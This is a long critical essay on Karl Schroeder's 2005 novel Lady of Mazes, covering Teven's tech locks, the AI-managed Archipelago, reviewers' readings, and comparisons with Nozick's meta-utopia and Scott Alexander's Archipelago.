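# Karl Schroeder's Lady of Mazes and Deliberately Limited Technology

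## The novel, its author and the world of Teven

*Lady of Mazes* is a science-fiction novel by the Canadian writer Karl Schroeder, which Tor published in 2005. It is set in the far future, mostly in the outer solar system, among people who can alter nearly everything they see and hear. On Teven Coronal, an artificial world, communities that share the same land have each chosen which technologies will work among them, and a system called the tech locks enforces their choices. The Archipelago, a much larger civilization outside Teven, has the same kind of virtual reality but no locks, and very powerful AIs keep the peace there. The story starts when outsiders break Teven's locks. The characters then have to work out what the locks were for and whether people should limit their technology this way.

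### The author and the book

Schroeder, born in 1962, comes from a Mennonite family in Brandon, Manitoba, and has lived in Toronto since 1986. Perlmutter and Giesbrecht write in *Mennonite in the Solar System* that his fiction was drawing notice by the time he was 21, though not in his home town. In *My first novel*, Schroeder recalls finishing several novels that nobody bought, which he puts down to guessing at what readers wanted. He then spent seven years, off and on, writing *Ventus*, which he was sure would never sell. Tor published it in 2000, and the *New York Times Book Review* listed it among its notable books the following year. *Permanence* (2002) won an Aurora Award, the Canadian prize for science fiction, and he followed *Lady of Mazes* with the five adventure novels of the Virga series.

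He also works as a futurist, paid by clients to think through how new technologies might develop. The work began around 2005, when the Canadian army wanted a large collection of papers from its planning workshops condensed into a story that a general could follow. Schroeder wrote *Crisis in Zefra*, about peacekeepers in an invented African city-state. In io9's *Karl Schroeder Talks About Futurism vs. Science Fiction*, he explained the difference between his two jobs by saying that "as an SF writer I'm never required to be right." The army commissioned the story in the spring of 2005 and *Lady of Mazes* came out that July, so his consulting can have had little influence on the novel. If anything, the novel influenced the consulting. He told the same interviewer that the novel had proposed a new model of what it means to be human, and that he wanted to develop it in stories set much nearer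 the present.

He took a master's degree in strategic foresight in 2011 and still works in both foresight and fiction. In 2025 his newsletter, *Unapocalyptic*, carried notes on *Nightless*, a near-future novel in progress. A more recent essay there attacks SpaceX's plan to launch a million satellites as orbital data centres, arguing that the same rockets could carry sunshades to cool the Earth. His friend Paul Graham Raven (2026), in *week 49 / 2026*, objected that governments would treat the sunshades as permission to go on burning fuel. In the essay, as in *Lady of Mazes*, Schroeder treats a technology as something a society chooses and asks why it chose that one.

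The Tor hardback of *Lady of Mazes* ran to 286 pages, and 49th Shelf's *Lady of Mazes* listing dates the paperback to June 2006. There is a Spanish edition too, which pleased Schroeder particularly. On his own website's page for *Lady of Mazes* he writes that he "basically wrote" the novel for Europe, because he thought Europeans, who must constantly measure their own culture against America's, would see the point of a technology of cultural preservation. (He adds that Canadians would too.)

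The novel's relation to *Ventus* confuses people because *Ventus* was published first but is set later. *Ventus* concerns a planet of that name where the AIs that made it habitable now rule as gods, and where an agent of a dead machine intelligence known as 3340 is at large. *Lady of Mazes* goes back several centuries to the birth of 3340. Schroeder says the events of the two books have almost nothing else in common, and a reader can begin with either. He describes *Ventus* as being about people's relationship to nature and *Lady of Mazes* as being about their relationships with one another. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Schroeder, Karl* places both novels on the planet Ventus, but only *Ventus* is set there. A newer page for *Lady of Mazes* presents it as a sequel to a third book, *Stealing Worlds* (2019), in which AI slips out of human control in the near future. Together, the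 three stories span a thousand years.

### A ring beyond Jupiter

Teven is a ringworld, a gigantic spinning hoop. People live on its inner face, and the spin holds them to the ground much as gravity would. Larry Niven's ringworld, the best known in science fiction, circles a star. Schroeder's ringworlds, called coronals, are far smaller, each with roughly the surface area of Europe, and he takes some pride in the fact that they could be built. *Engineering Virga* describes the design as a rotating cylinder woven from carbon nanotubes, which could be 5,000 kilometres or more across.

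A ring 5,000 kilometres in diameter with Europe's area of ten million square kilometres would be about 650 kilometres wide. It would have to turn about once every 53 minutes to imitate Earth's gravity, far too fast for its rotation to provide day and night. That is presumably why each coronal has a mirror at its centre to create them, a feature Russ Allbery mentions in his 2005 review.

Little of this is obvious from the ground. In the opening chapter, which BingeBooks' *Lady of Mazes* page reproduces, the heroine looks out over redwood forest to mountains two hundred kilometres away. Jupiter hangs on one side of the sky, and the pastel curves of the Lethe Nebula, the region of space where Teven lies, are on the other. Millions of people live on the ring but know very little about it. The founders, who set everything up hundreds of years earlier, are close to myth. When a friend of the heroine's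 drops out of sight, people gossip that he is busy with something to do with "science", a word they don't seem to understand, and has been babbling about travelling through space.

### Inscape, animas and Societies

Inscape is a shared virtual reality laid over the physical world. Implants in the nervous system send images and sounds directly to a person's senses. Sensors are everywhere, down to the specks of dust floating in a bedroom, so the system can follow what everyone is doing. AIs manage what reaches each person. Livia Kodaly, the heroine, has two software agents that appear to her as tiny faeries because she likes them that way. They reduce the chatter of everyone she knows to its gist.

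People can also remove things from their perceptions. Early on her first morning in the book, Livia is a guest in a country house and does not feel like talking to anyone there, so she removes the other occupants from her senses, though they are still in the building. According to Allbery, someone who shuts others out also disappears from their perceptions, so privacy is available at any moment, even in a crowd. In Reactor's *Happiness, Meaning and Significance* (2008), the novelist Jo Walton describes a stranger case, in which two people can be right next to each other while the first sees the second as a tree and the second sees nobody.

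So much absence would wreck any social life without the anima, an AI imitation of a particular person. Someone who wants to leave a conversation can leave behind an anima that looks and acts like them and keeps talking. When they return, they "back-step", replaying what the anima said and heard, and then take its place. Allbery notes that a person who is getting too angry can also drop out, let the anima stay civil for a while, and return when calm.

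Breakfast at the country house shows how complicated this gets. The hostess fries eggs and talks to an anima of Livia while the hostess's own anima talks to a violinist. Livia sends a second anima to join the violinist, skims what the first has been saying at the stove, and takes its place halfway through an argument about politics. When the talk turns to a painful part of her past, she leaves an anima to finish the conversation and goes to sit down, which she thinks is only a bit rude.

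People are responsible for what their animas do. Overnight, one of Livia's fought a duel and lost, so she will lose some "authority", the political standing that everyone in her community gains and loses. Another encouraged an old friend to come by in the morning for an expedition she would rather have avoided. She grumbles but accepts both. Animas are such accurate imitations that it is hard to say exactly what they leave out. They tend to know a person's character better than the person does, so Livia assumes that she would have fought the duel herself.

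A Society is the crowd of such figures, chosen friends and relations, that a person carries around. Some stand in mid-air and others are deep in conversation. The real person may be controlling a figure at that moment, or it may be running on its own, and Livia often has no pressing need to know which. That morning the anima of an acquaintance who is far away tells her that her closest friend, Aaron, has left the city. Livia is hurt that he left no anima behind for her, which is an affront and maybe a deliberate insult. She does not much mind his absence itself, since everybody isolates themselves now and then to stay sane.

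### Manifolds

People on Teven filter in groups, although filtering of this kind could easily give every person a private world. A manifold is a community whose members share a culture, a set of permitted technologies and a version of visible reality. They also share their land with other manifolds, mostly without seeing them. Schroeder opens the novel with a line from the political theorist Langdon Winner, that different ideas of social and political life "entail different technologies for their realization", and a manifold is a concrete example of that idea. Some manifolds are old and have religions from Earth, others are small and recent, and a few do without inscape entirely.

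Livia's first official journey into another manifold, some months before the main story, shows how two people in the same place can be in different worlds. She joins an expedition to settle the affairs of the drummers, a small sect who sought the divine through rhythm and whose last member has just died. A young man named Rene looks after the horses. Their road runs above the valley where the drummers' city stands, but anyone in Livia's manifold sees only trees there.

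Livia begins by making herself stop noticing the buildings and aircraft trails of home. Her implants register the shift in her attention, the tech locks respond, and a path opens where she had seen only impenetrable undergrowth. She then listens for rhythm in the wind, the birdsong and finally the horses' hooves. As she starts to find it, the city appears among the tree trunks. Rene cannot manage the change. He fades from her view with an embarrassed frown, and she hears nothing when he tries to speak. He is still physically travelling with her, and he rejoins her in the ruins once he has let go of his old habits of mind.

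The border between two manifolds therefore depends at least as much on habits of mind as on geography, and people leave a manifold the same way they enter it. Livia and Rene find a body in a tower in the ruins, beside a barrel of rainwater that drips steadily onto a drum. This last drummer could have rejoined the rest of humanity at any moment by wishing to be elsewhere, but chose to die alone. Closing a manifold takes a unanimous vote, and Livia withholds hers for as long as the drum still beats, which displeases her neighbours, who wanted the land.

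Those neighbours are the people of Westerhaven, Livia's own manifold and the most cosmopolitan one in the story. Westerhaven has flying cars, skyscrapers, opera, duels over ideas, and Societies and animas. Its citizens regard themselves as the diplomats of Teven, who gather and preserve everyone else's culture. Livia's friend Lucius calls them "butterfly collectors" and says that hardly anyone he knows has the courage to go anywhere really foreign. The drummers' case supports his criticism. The expedition's official purpose was to preserve a culture, but six people had told Livia privately that the real aim was to recover the resources.

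Raven, the neighboring manifold, appears to be Westerhaven's opposite because its people live close to nature with no overt technology. Animals and trees there are persons who talk, and Ursula Pflug, reviewing the book for Strange Horizons, calls the culture neoanimist. Robots and similar machines cannot appear in Raven, but machines too small to see maintain the forest, and the talking animals are as artificial as anything in Westerhaven. Raven's people know that advanced technology keeps them alive but prefer to describe it in other terms. In *The Tech Locks*, Schroeder recounts how a Raven man in the novel explains the locks by speaking of a great spirit. The two manifolds have about equally advanced technology, but they differ in how much of it their people wish to see and use, and in what they call it.

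### The characters and the plot

Livia is a young singer who trained as a diplomat and gave it up. As children she and Aaron Varese were caught in an accident that knocked out inscape over a whole area. Most of the others who survived the crash later died or lost hope because, as Pflug tells it, they could not grasp that a thunderstorm or a lack of food was real. Westerhaven credits Livia with leading the way out, which she does not remember doing. The experience left her unusually good at moving between manifolds, but it left Aaron impatient with them. He thinks everyone should abandon the manifolds and live together, and does not see, in Livia's words, "why we should deliberately limit our realities." Qiingi Voicewalker, a warrior of Raven, becomes the best advocate of the opposite view. Lucius Xavier, the older family friend who made the remark about butterflies, is a traveller and a sly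 politician.

Lucius persuades Livia to help him investigate sightings of "Impossibles", things that the tech locks should have kept out, along the edge of Westerhaven. They follow the trail into Raven, where strangers arrive with forbidden gifts and claim to be the people's mythical ancestors. Lucius disappears and Livia flees home. The strangers turn out to be invaders, followers of 3340, who can dissolve the locks and with them the manifolds, and Westerhaven falls too. Livia, Aaron and Qiingi escape from the ring in a flying house and reach the Archipelago, where they look for help and for the source of the attack. They become involved in the politics of a civilization under the benign control of the anecliptics, its most powerful and remote AIs. The only apparent way out of that control is the Good Book, a role-playing system whose users organize themselves by following its rules. After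 learning its secret, Livia returns to Teven to confront 3340. She stops it through what Publishers Weekly's *Lady of Mazes* review describes as a sacrifice of herself. Teven survives, but its people can no longer be ignorant of the worlds outside, and the tech locks begin to spread beyond it.

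## How the tech locks work, and the argument for them

The tech locks are based on a theory about how technologies spread, which Qiingi explains in the novel. He says nobody can have just one technology, any more than a house can have just one silverfish. Technologies "come in families, like people", and anyone who adopts one will sooner or later adopt the rest. Keeping the others out doesn't help much, because they are still nearby and the one already adopted is a constant reminder of them. Each family also brings its own way of life, so someone who adopts a single foreign tool has started to wonder about living differently, and Qiingi considers that doubt a harm in itself.

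As Qiingi tells it, the founders of Teven drew up the family trees of all the technologies, then built a "meta-technology" that could suppress any of the others. A community specifies how it wants to live, and the meta-technology removes whatever conflicts with that life. In the speech, which Schroeder quotes in his essay on the locks, Qiingi adds that the families overlap and change over time, so a person adopting a tool can seldom tell what else it will bring with it. The family trees are meant to answer that question. In an ordinary ban, legislators pick out a device they dislike, whereas the people of a manifold choose a life and leave the system to work out which devices fit.

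### From a way of life to a blocked gun

Parker, in *Karl Schroeder, Lady of Mazes*, gives the example of guns in Raven. Raven's people have asked for a life close to nature, in which warriors matter. A gun presumably brings with it foundries, gunpowder and factories, along with a kind of fighting in which anybody can kill a trained warrior from a distance. These conflict with the life Raven's people asked for, so the system, which Parker pictures as a master database of what may exist where, keeps guns out. A gun carried in from Westerhaven would not work, and Jim's Reviews' *Lady of Mazes by Karl Schroeder* (2006) says the same of Westerhaven's technology in general. SFFWorld's *Lady of Mazes by Karl Schroeder* (2006) points out that the limits cover people as well as devices. A traveller who kept thinking like a Westerhavener would presumably not reach Raven, just as Rene could not at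 first reach the drummers' city.

Parker advises readers to treat the engineering as magic. Paul Witcover, in a review that Schroeder quotes on his website, mentions programmable matter and neural implants. Programmable matter makes it easier to imagine how a gun could fail, and the implants control what people perceive. According to Challenging Destiny's *Lady of Mazes, Karl Schroeder*, inscape can even steer people's bodies around obstacles they cannot perceive, without their noticing. This concealment makes sense if Qiingi is right that a foreign tool does harm merely by reminding people of another life, because a lock that disabled the tool but left it visible would not prevent that harm.

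### "Technology is legislation"

In the essay, Schroeder argues for the locks in his own voice, with the slogan "technology is legislation". Langdon Winner, the political theorist whose line opens the novel, was using the phrase decades earlier. In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) contrasted two views. One is that technology causes problems that governments must manage by passing laws. The other, which he preferred, is that technology is already a kind of law, because technical systems shape what people do much as statutes would.

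Nobody votes on this kind of law, and Schroeder argues that people rarely consent to it in any other way. His favourite example is *Singin' in the Rain*, in which silent-film actors must adapt to talking pictures or lose their work. He argues that the market, which people usually credit with such changes, is driven by forces that are often irrational, and that people adopt gadgets less convenient than the old ones because everybody around them has. In practice, he says, "the choice is not yours to make," even though anyone can in theory refuse the electric light, the telephone or the internet.

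Schroeder also asks why, if new technologies make life easier, the Western world suffers from so much stress and lost sleep. This part is weak, since he gives no figures and no comparison with earlier centuries, but his argument about the pressure to adopt technology does not depend on it. A person who holds out alone is at a disadvantage, even if everybody would be happier had nobody adopted the technology. Abstaining individually therefore will not work, which is a good reason for a community to choose together. Choosing together also creates a difficulty, because Schroeder describes the aim as power "over your own life", while the locks enforce the way of life a whole community has chosen, so somebody in Raven who wants a telephone has to leave.

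Schroeder's larger target is science fiction, which he thinks takes it for granted that people must let their inventions change them. He singles out the technological singularity, the idea that technical change will accelerate beyond human understanding or control. He thinks its admirers are celebrating their own helplessness. In Charles Stross's novel *Singularity Sky*, the casual arrival of machines that end scarcity wipes out an entire culture. People in such stories have infinite power as long as they go along with technological change, but no power to oppose it. Schroeder compares trusting that new technology will always help to trusting that natural selection would never hurt anyone. He also cites Easter Island, whose wood-based economy worked well until the islanders cut down the last tree. This example somewhat weakens his argument, because by his account nobody forced the islanders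 to do it, and a community with full control over its technology could still make the same mistake.

He therefore concludes that choosing one's technologies should be a right at least as basic as voting, because technology sets the rules people live by.

Parker objects to Qiingi's premise that each family of technologies brings a particular way of life. The Aztecs and the ancient Egyptians had roughly comparable technology, and both built pyramids under rigid hierarchies, yet their societies were very different. The objection is weaker against Schroeder's essay, which relies only on the milder claim that some technologies make some ways of life very hard to keep up. But if only the milder claim is true, the locks can protect a culture but can't produce one, and much would still depend on what people did with their permitted tools.

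Schroeder expected readers to hear "stop progress!" in his argument, but he denies that he is recommending a return to the land. The locks allow unlimited technological advance for those who want it, farming for those who want that, and anything in between. The range on Teven is certainly wide. Sam Reader, quoted in *Six very strange political systems in SFF* (Zeringue, 2016), mentions a manifold that runs on the logic of cartoons, for people born with mental impairments. Sauve, a friendly critic, describes the locks in *Lady of Mazes, Karl Schroeder* as safeguards that societies put in place "to prevent further progress", which is accurate for Raven but wrong for the system as a whole. Still, nobody seems to be advancing very fast in a world where people gossip about "science" as though it were an odd private hobby.

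In a 2020 interview, outlined in Danaylov's *Canadian SF Author Karl Schroeder* (2020), Schroeder returned to *Lady of Mazes* and argued that constraints are the best way to become more creative. This is a different defence of limits, since it would apply even to people under no pressure from their neighbours.

### How the locks fail

The Impossibles that appear in Raven include robots. In David Switzer's account of the novel, also titled *Lady of Mazes* (2015), one of the founders visits an astonished Livia and asks her to investigate. Posing as ancestors is a clever way for the strangers who follow to gain entry, because their forbidden gifts come with the kind of mythical explanation that Raven's people already give for advanced technology.

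The ancestors take over Raven and lead its warriors against Westerhaven. The horizon between the two manifolds collapses, and monsters from Raven's myths cross over to pillage and kill. Westerhaven's founder tells Livia that the ancestors serve 3340. About a third of the way through the book, Livia's civilization is gone. The invaders say they have come to "bring your people out of their fantasy-land and back to reality." Pflug, in her Strange Horizons review, takes their real purpose to be a monoculture. Either way, events bear out Qiingi's warning about silverfish, that a whole way of life follows from a few gifts.

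### Who runs the locks, and who can leave

Communities on Teven choose how to live, but it is less clear who controls the system that enforces the choice. Pflug notes that residents can pick whichever manifold they like, while the founders had the much greater power of designing the worlds on offer. She wonders why so few people question them. The novel offers a partial answer, since some manifolds are newer than the founders' day and nobody can close one without a unanimous vote. But whoever decided which family of technologies each tool belongs to also decided, in effect, what later communities could have, and Schroeder's essay offers no way to appeal against that map or correct it. If technology is legislation, then so are the tech locks, and they were written centuries ago by people who also hid Teven's history and the existence of other worlds from those who would have to live with the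 result.

Anyone is free to leave a manifold, but leaving requires a change of mind that, as Allbery notes, comes much more easily to some people than to others. Most people spend their lives in one culture, and Reader counts Livia among the few who can perceive several. Leaving must be hardest for children. A child in Raven who would be happier in Westerhaven first has to suspect that such a life exists, and the locks work by keeping reminders of it away. Qiingi wants to shut out the same doubt that would prompt an unhappy person to leave. Neither his speech nor Schroeder's essay resolves this problem.

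It matters more if some communities are bad. Parker observes that all of Teven's small kingdoms seem pleasant, and asks what like-minded people would build if they had complete control. She suggests that the Puritans left a fairly tolerant England because they wanted a stricter society, and that they persecuted people once they had it. (She says they burned witches, but New England hanged people convicted of witchcraft.) The locks would not prevent a manifold like that, and children raised there would be the least likely to find the way out.

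### Dangers from next door and from outside

Schroeder allows a manifold to advance without limit, so one could build something capable of killing everyone on the ring. The locks would stop its devices from working in other manifolds. But the manifolds share the same land and air, so an engineered disease might reach the neighbours whatever technology they had chosen. Schroeder does not discuss this problem in his essay. The invasion does not settle it either, because 3340's followers come from outside and dissolve the locks.

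The novel has more to offer on whether a community can defend itself with tools it has renounced. Raven falls quickly, but so does Westerhaven, with all its machines, so Raven's lack of the right weapons can't fully explain its defeat. Both communities had relied on the locks and had little else to protect them. Livia survives partly thanks to her childhood accident, as Challenging Destiny notes. Any community could practise living without inscape, whatever technology it had renounced, but nobody on Teven seems to have done so. Getting help is harder. Qiingi leaves the ring in a flying house, which nobody in Raven could have supplied, so his people's way of life comes to depend on neighbours who had not renounced such things.

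Teven's many ways of life had also survived under a much stronger power's protection, which the ring's people knew nothing about. *Book Note* (DD-B, 2006) explains that the anecliptics, the AIs who keep the Archipelago peaceful, had closed the ring's region to human beings.

When Livia returns, DD-B finds Teven different but "a bit the same". Pflug reports that the locks spread because most people, once they hear of them, want them. This could be the novel's answer to the worry about consent, since these people, unlike those who grew up on Teven, know of other ways to live. But Schroeder only asserts that most people want the locks, and he does so hurriedly. James Schellenberg, the reviewer for Challenging Destiny, thought the characters' final choices about technology were too compressed and abstract to have much force.

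### Alexander's Archipelago and Nozick's meta-utopia

Nine years after the novel came out, the blogger Scott Alexander's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) described an imaginary world much like Teven. Its islands correspond to Schroeder's manifolds. Alexander named this world Archipelago, but it has little in common with Schroeder's Archipelago, the civilization without locks.

In Alexander's version, a wizard reveals a set of unsettled islands and gives a free ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Conservatives found communities that allow only wholesome films. People who want to lose weight found communities where nobody may leave an open box of doughnuts in the doctors' lounge. Alexander was on a diet himself and knew he would take a doughnut whenever a colleague brought them in, and being told he was free to refuse didn't help. Schroeder makes much the same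 complaint about the telephone.

A world government, UniGov, holds the islands together. The copy of the post at Slate Star Codex Abridged (2014) describes its duties. UniGov bans war and keeps a common army to enforce the ban. The army can also stop one community's carbon emissions if they threaten the others. UniGov prevents outsiders from bringing televisions to people who have chosen a primitive life. Every child must take a class from a UniGov representative about the other communities and how to reach them, and anyone who wants to leave gets a free ticket.

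These rules deal with shared dangers, common defence and children, which Schroeder's essay barely discusses. The drawback is that they need a central government strong enough to burn down a city that tries to stop people leaving, which Alexander says it would do. His compulsory class also gives children the reminder that Qiingi wants to keep out. Alexander accepts some doubt inside each community in return for a real right to leave, and he seems to have the stronger argument on that point.

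One version of the post describes an earlier Archipelago that is even closer to the novel. In 2011 Alexander belonged to an online world-building game in which some players wanted jousting knights and others wanted mile-long starships, and nobody could explain why the starships hadn't conquered the knights. He started a parallel game in which each group applied with a homeland and the level of technology and magic they thought best for human flourishing, and a field held the homeland at exactly that level. About two dozen people joined, and the game went quiet after a year or so. The field is almost the same as the tech locks, but it fixes a level of technology, whereas Schroeder's locks sort technologies by the way of life they go with. Alexander says he came up with the idea independently. He does not mention Schroeder, and there is no evidence that the novel influenced him.

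He does acknowledge a likeness to the philosopher Robert Nozick, who ended *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with a similar proposal. Nozick's minimal state protects people's rights and leaves them free to form whatever communities they like. Essential Scholars' *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains that Nozick thought people differ too much for any one community to be best for all of them. The state would be a "meta-utopia", a setting in which many utopias could exist.

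Bader's *The framework for utopia* sets out the reasoning more exactly. Nozick supposes that people can create worlds, along with their inhabitants, by imagining them, and that the inhabitants can do the same. A world is stable if none of its inhabitants can imagine another world that they believe to be stable and would rather live in. A stable world is a utopia for its inhabitants. If communities take the place of worlds, a framework is a meta-utopia when every community within it is stable. Bader notes that real life differs from the model because moving is difficult and communities can interfere with one another or coerce their members. Staying therefore shows contentment only if people could have left freely and without any difficulty.

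Teven does well on ease of moving between worlds but worse on a rule that Nozick added to his model, which forbids a world's creator to specify what its inhabitants prefer. Without the rule, anyone could fill a dreadful world with people who thought it the best possible, and its stability would not show that it was good. Teven's founders did not go that far, but they designed worlds that shape what people born there notice and can imagine. If nobody leaves a manifold, the reason may be that life there is good or that its people cannot imagine any other.

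On LessWrong, a forum largely about reasoning and AI, a user named EverythingWrongWithSSC objected that Alexander's scheme needs a magician and empty islands, so it implies nothing about real-world politics. A commenter replied that no model transfers completely, and that a good one draws attention to what matters in a decision. Alexander claims little more than that. He points out that Americans can easily move between fifty states with different laws but hardly ever do so for political reasons, and he offers the Archipelago as a pure case for comparison. The commenter's reply is fair on that point, but it doesn't answer the same critic's question about who would control UniGov's army, which is much the same as Pflug's question about Teven's founders.

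The critic also predicted that if anybody could leave and start again, most communities would break up until they contained one or two people. On Teven, the locks and the effort of crossing between manifolds work against this. In Schroeder's Archipelago, which has inscape but no locks, each citizen already lives in a private version of reality.

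## The Archipelago, a civilization run by AIs

More than a trillion people live in the solar system of *Lady of Mazes*, most of them away from Earth and many on coronals like Teven. Nearly all belong to the Archipelago. They have inscape, as Livia's people do, but no tech locks. Each community on Teven decides together what its members will see and use, while in the Archipelago AIs decide this for each person separately and also arrange much of that person's life.

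### Life inside a narrative

Schroeder calls this customized reality a narrative. *Schroeder, Karl -- Lady of Mazes*, a review written about seven years after the novel came out, gives the clearest description of how one works. A narrative steers people towards friends they can care about, careers that suit their talents and causes they will find satisfying. People who hate being managed get a narrative in which they fight the system and seem to be winning. The reviewer compared narratives to personalized search, where a company decides what each user finds, and admitted to not having suspected Google of this in 2005.

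Parker also mentions "sympathy agents", which soothe the slightest hurt. The gentlest methods can be the most troubling, as when a citizen named Ishani has doubts about her life and her narrative coaxes her to forget them. In the book-club discussion Mallozzi (2011) hosted in *February 14 2011 Lady of Mazes by Karl Schroeder*, one reader noted that the program was doing what it judged best for Ishani, but that she came to see it as interference.

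People who grow up this way can be helpless in the physical world. DD-B reports that some of them don't think to swim when they fall into a river, or to hold on to the edge of a cliff. The inscape crash in Livia's childhood exposed the same weakness on Teven, but the Archipelago depends on inscape even more.

The private worlds are also much alike. Bryan, a reviewer on Goodreads, describes the Archipelago as a place where everybody does the same things over and over while the system hides this from them. According to *"Lady of the Mazes" by Karl Schroeder* (2007), a blogger's report on a meeting of the FACT reading group, a minor character argues that without locks a person becomes wallpaper, saying and doing what billions of others say and do. The blogger could not see why, arguing that the freedom to use any technology should make lives richer and that people can turn down particular tools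 without their society banning whole classes of them.

Lives in the Archipelago are alike partly because so many people live there. Even if the AIs could devise a million different kinds of life, a trillion people would average a million to each kind. Sameness alone is a minor problem, since billions of parents have raised children in much the same way, and their work was worth doing because their children needed them. The greater problem is that people in the Archipelago cannot tell whether anything depends on them, because a narrative can make them feel needed whether or not they are.

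### Votes, the Government, gods and anecliptics

A "vote" in the Archipelago is an AI with a personality, which forms out of the shared interests of part of the population and looks after those interests. Nobody has to organize a party or stand for office. A vote can presumably speak for its people all the time, whereas an elected politician hears from them every few years. Allbery admired the idea as a take on politics in emergent systems, whose order arises from many small interactions without anyone planning it. The idea has a flaw, because votes form around what people want, and narratives influence those wants. If narratives dispel the doubts of everyone like Ishani, no vote will form to represent the doubters.

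The Government is also an AI. Pflug treats it as a character in her Strange Horizons review, listing "someone called the Government" among those the travellers meet. Bryan calls it open source, as does Trey, a reader who reviewed the novel on PaperBackSwap. In software, that means anyone may read the code and propose changes, which suggests that citizens can at least see how the Government works.

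In the review that Schroeder quotes on his website, Paul Witcover also mentions godlike beings who were once human. They seem to hold no office and to pursue their own aims, and they leave ordinary people alone unless those people get in the way. They show that a human in this world can become something much more powerful but no longer human.

The anecliptics rank above all of these. They live in the Lethe Nebula, and nobody in the story seems to know what they are or where they came from. They maintain the jets of matter from the sun that provide most of the civilization's building material. They also decide where people may go. Teven lies in the Fallow Lands, a region they have closed to humans, and the Archipelago's citizens don't know anyone lives there.

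They leave almost everything else to the votes, the Government and the narratives. But because they supply a trillion people with raw materials, they hardly need to give orders. Witcover writes of an "invisible hand" that assures "a sterile peace and order". Aditya Prasad, another Goodreads reviewer, singles out quieter safeguards: a "whisper network" that prevents detailed communication over long distances, and firebreaks that keep the system from reaching a critical state, in which a small disturbance can spread without limit.

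### The case for the anecliptics, and against them

Trey notes that wars with billions of casualties are minor events in this setting's history. Anyone who wants to remove the anecliptics has to explain why such wars would not return. Under their rule, a trillion people have what they need, including company and work they enjoy. The anecliptics even tolerate dissent, since people known as versos reject inscape and nobody seems to punish them. A somewhat sterile peace seems well worth accepting if the alternative is another war on that scale.

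Walton describes the citizens as "happy and fulfilled within their ultimately meaningless experience" and wonders whether the meaninglessness matters if they believe that what they do is important. Two commenters on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, debated much the same question without mentioning the novel. One argued that purposelessness is only a feeling, so engineers could design future minds never to have it. The other replied that such a mind would be Nietzsche's Last Man, who lives in comfort, claims to have invented happiness, and has given up everything in himself that might object.

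Robert Nozick, whose meta-utopia resembles Teven, also imagined an experience machine that could give people any experiences they liked. He thought most of us would refuse to plug in, because we want to do things and not just feel as though we had. A narrative is less extreme than his machine. The friends it finds for someone are presumably real, and a career that suits their talents may produce something other people can use. Harvey Lederman, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, takes up a related worry about our own future in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, where he considers what would give life meaning if AI did everything better than people do. The people in his scenario would at least know their situation, whereas a narrative can hide it from the person living in it.

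That concealment is the best argument against the Archipelago. When Ishani begins to object, the system tries to dispel the objection. If she became content again, her contentment would be poor evidence that she had a good life, just as staying in a community shows little when leaving is hard. People also have to take the anecliptics' kindness on trust, because nobody can vote them out and they explain themselves to no one. The review that compared narratives to search engines complained that the novel's superhuman minds are opaque half the time, enforcing rigid rules for no obvious reason, and petty schemers the other half. This is a fair criticism of the writing, but citizens of the Archipelago would have just as much trouble judging their rulers.

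The two sides are partly arguing about different things. The anecliptics provide the peace and the building materials, while the doubt about whether anything matters comes from the narratives. Teven had the peace and materials without the doubt. It lay inside the anecliptics' closed region for centuries, and its people still fought over politics, lost standing for their mistakes and cast votes that could keep a dead man's culture open. Teven's few million people were easier to keep at peace than a trillion, but the example suggests that Walton's "free or happy" is a harsher choice than the anecliptics' rule requires.

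### Three exiles and a dissenter

Livia, Aaron and Qiingi reach the Archipelago without their Societies and without a shared culture to guide their behavior. Arthur Bangs, SFFWorld's reviewer, thinks the book's most surprising turn is that their mission now matters less than how this affects them. They become isolated even from one another, and their personal troubles threaten the rescue of Teven as much as any enemy does.

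Aaron had always wanted to be rid of the locks, and he believes people cannot live authentic lives without complete technological freedom. In the Archipelago, where no locks stop him, he tells lies about Livia that give her a false public persona. It is odd that he does this to his closest friend, since back home he complained that manifolds kept people from reality. The reader in Mallozzi's discussion compared him with Ishani's narrative, because he too manipulates a woman's life for what he thinks is her good. Livia feels betrayed, but she plays the part well enough to help all three of them.

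Qiingi, by contrast, knew that Raven's forest was artificial and was content there anyway. Pflug finds this hard to believe, but she admires him as a conscience for Livia and for the reader. By his own theory, the Archipelago must be nearly the worst place possible, because it has every family of technologies at once and no agreed way of life for them to serve.

The companions eventually split up and take different sides in a war between two superhuman powers, both of which want the tech locks gone. The FACT blogger thought these choices were arbitrary and stopped caring about the characters. Bangs thought the choices followed from each person's past and culture. Aaron's case supports Bangs, since Aaron had wanted the manifolds gone long before he met anyone who could destroy them.

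Doran Morss, a rich individualist whom they meet, objects to inscape itself. Inscape is everywhere in the Archipelago and controls how people perceive their world, so its critics must rely on senses that it supplies. Morss is rich enough to own a small world, which gives him some distance from the civilization he criticizes, but this can't be a general remedy because a trillion people cannot each have a world. A manifold gives ordinary people a similar power to keep things out, if they can agree with their neighbours about what to exclude. There is also a narrative for rebels, so anyone less independent than Morss could spend a lifetime opposing inscape inside a story that inscape had arranged.

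### What the Good Book does

The Good Book seems to let people run their affairs without the anecliptics or any other AI. Each user takes on a role and follows its rules for how to deal with the people they meet, who are playing roles of their own, and when to switch roles. Users also get tasks from the Book.

Suppose, to invent an example, that a woman playing a messenger meets a man playing a host. Her rules require her to pass on the last request she heard. His require him to grant it if he can, and otherwise to become a messenger and carry it further. After enough of these small exchanges, most requests will have reached somebody who can grant them, although nobody has made a plan or knows where all the requests went.

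This works well enough that the Book becomes very popular and starts to take over from the votes and the Government. Its rules are open source and seem to have evolved naturally from the Archipelago's society. Citizens tired of being looked after could easily find the Book attractive, because using it means other people depend on them.

The secret is that people following rules of this kind can also carry out a computation. For example, people in a field could each watch two others and keep a hand up unless both of those people have theirs up. Each person would then work like a logic gate, one of the simple switches in a computer chip. With enough people in the right arrangement, the group could run any program a computer can run using that single rule. Prasad was struck by the same idea in the novel, where computing emerges from people following simple rules as they meet. Parker adds that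 the newest version of the Book is called 3340.

3340, the power that conquered Teven, is a mind made up of the people using the Book. They had taken up the Book to escape rule by AIs, but by following it they became parts of a new AI. Prasad's review suggests that someone found the crucial rules by brute-force computation, trying possibilities until something worked, rather than writing them out of wisdom or malice.

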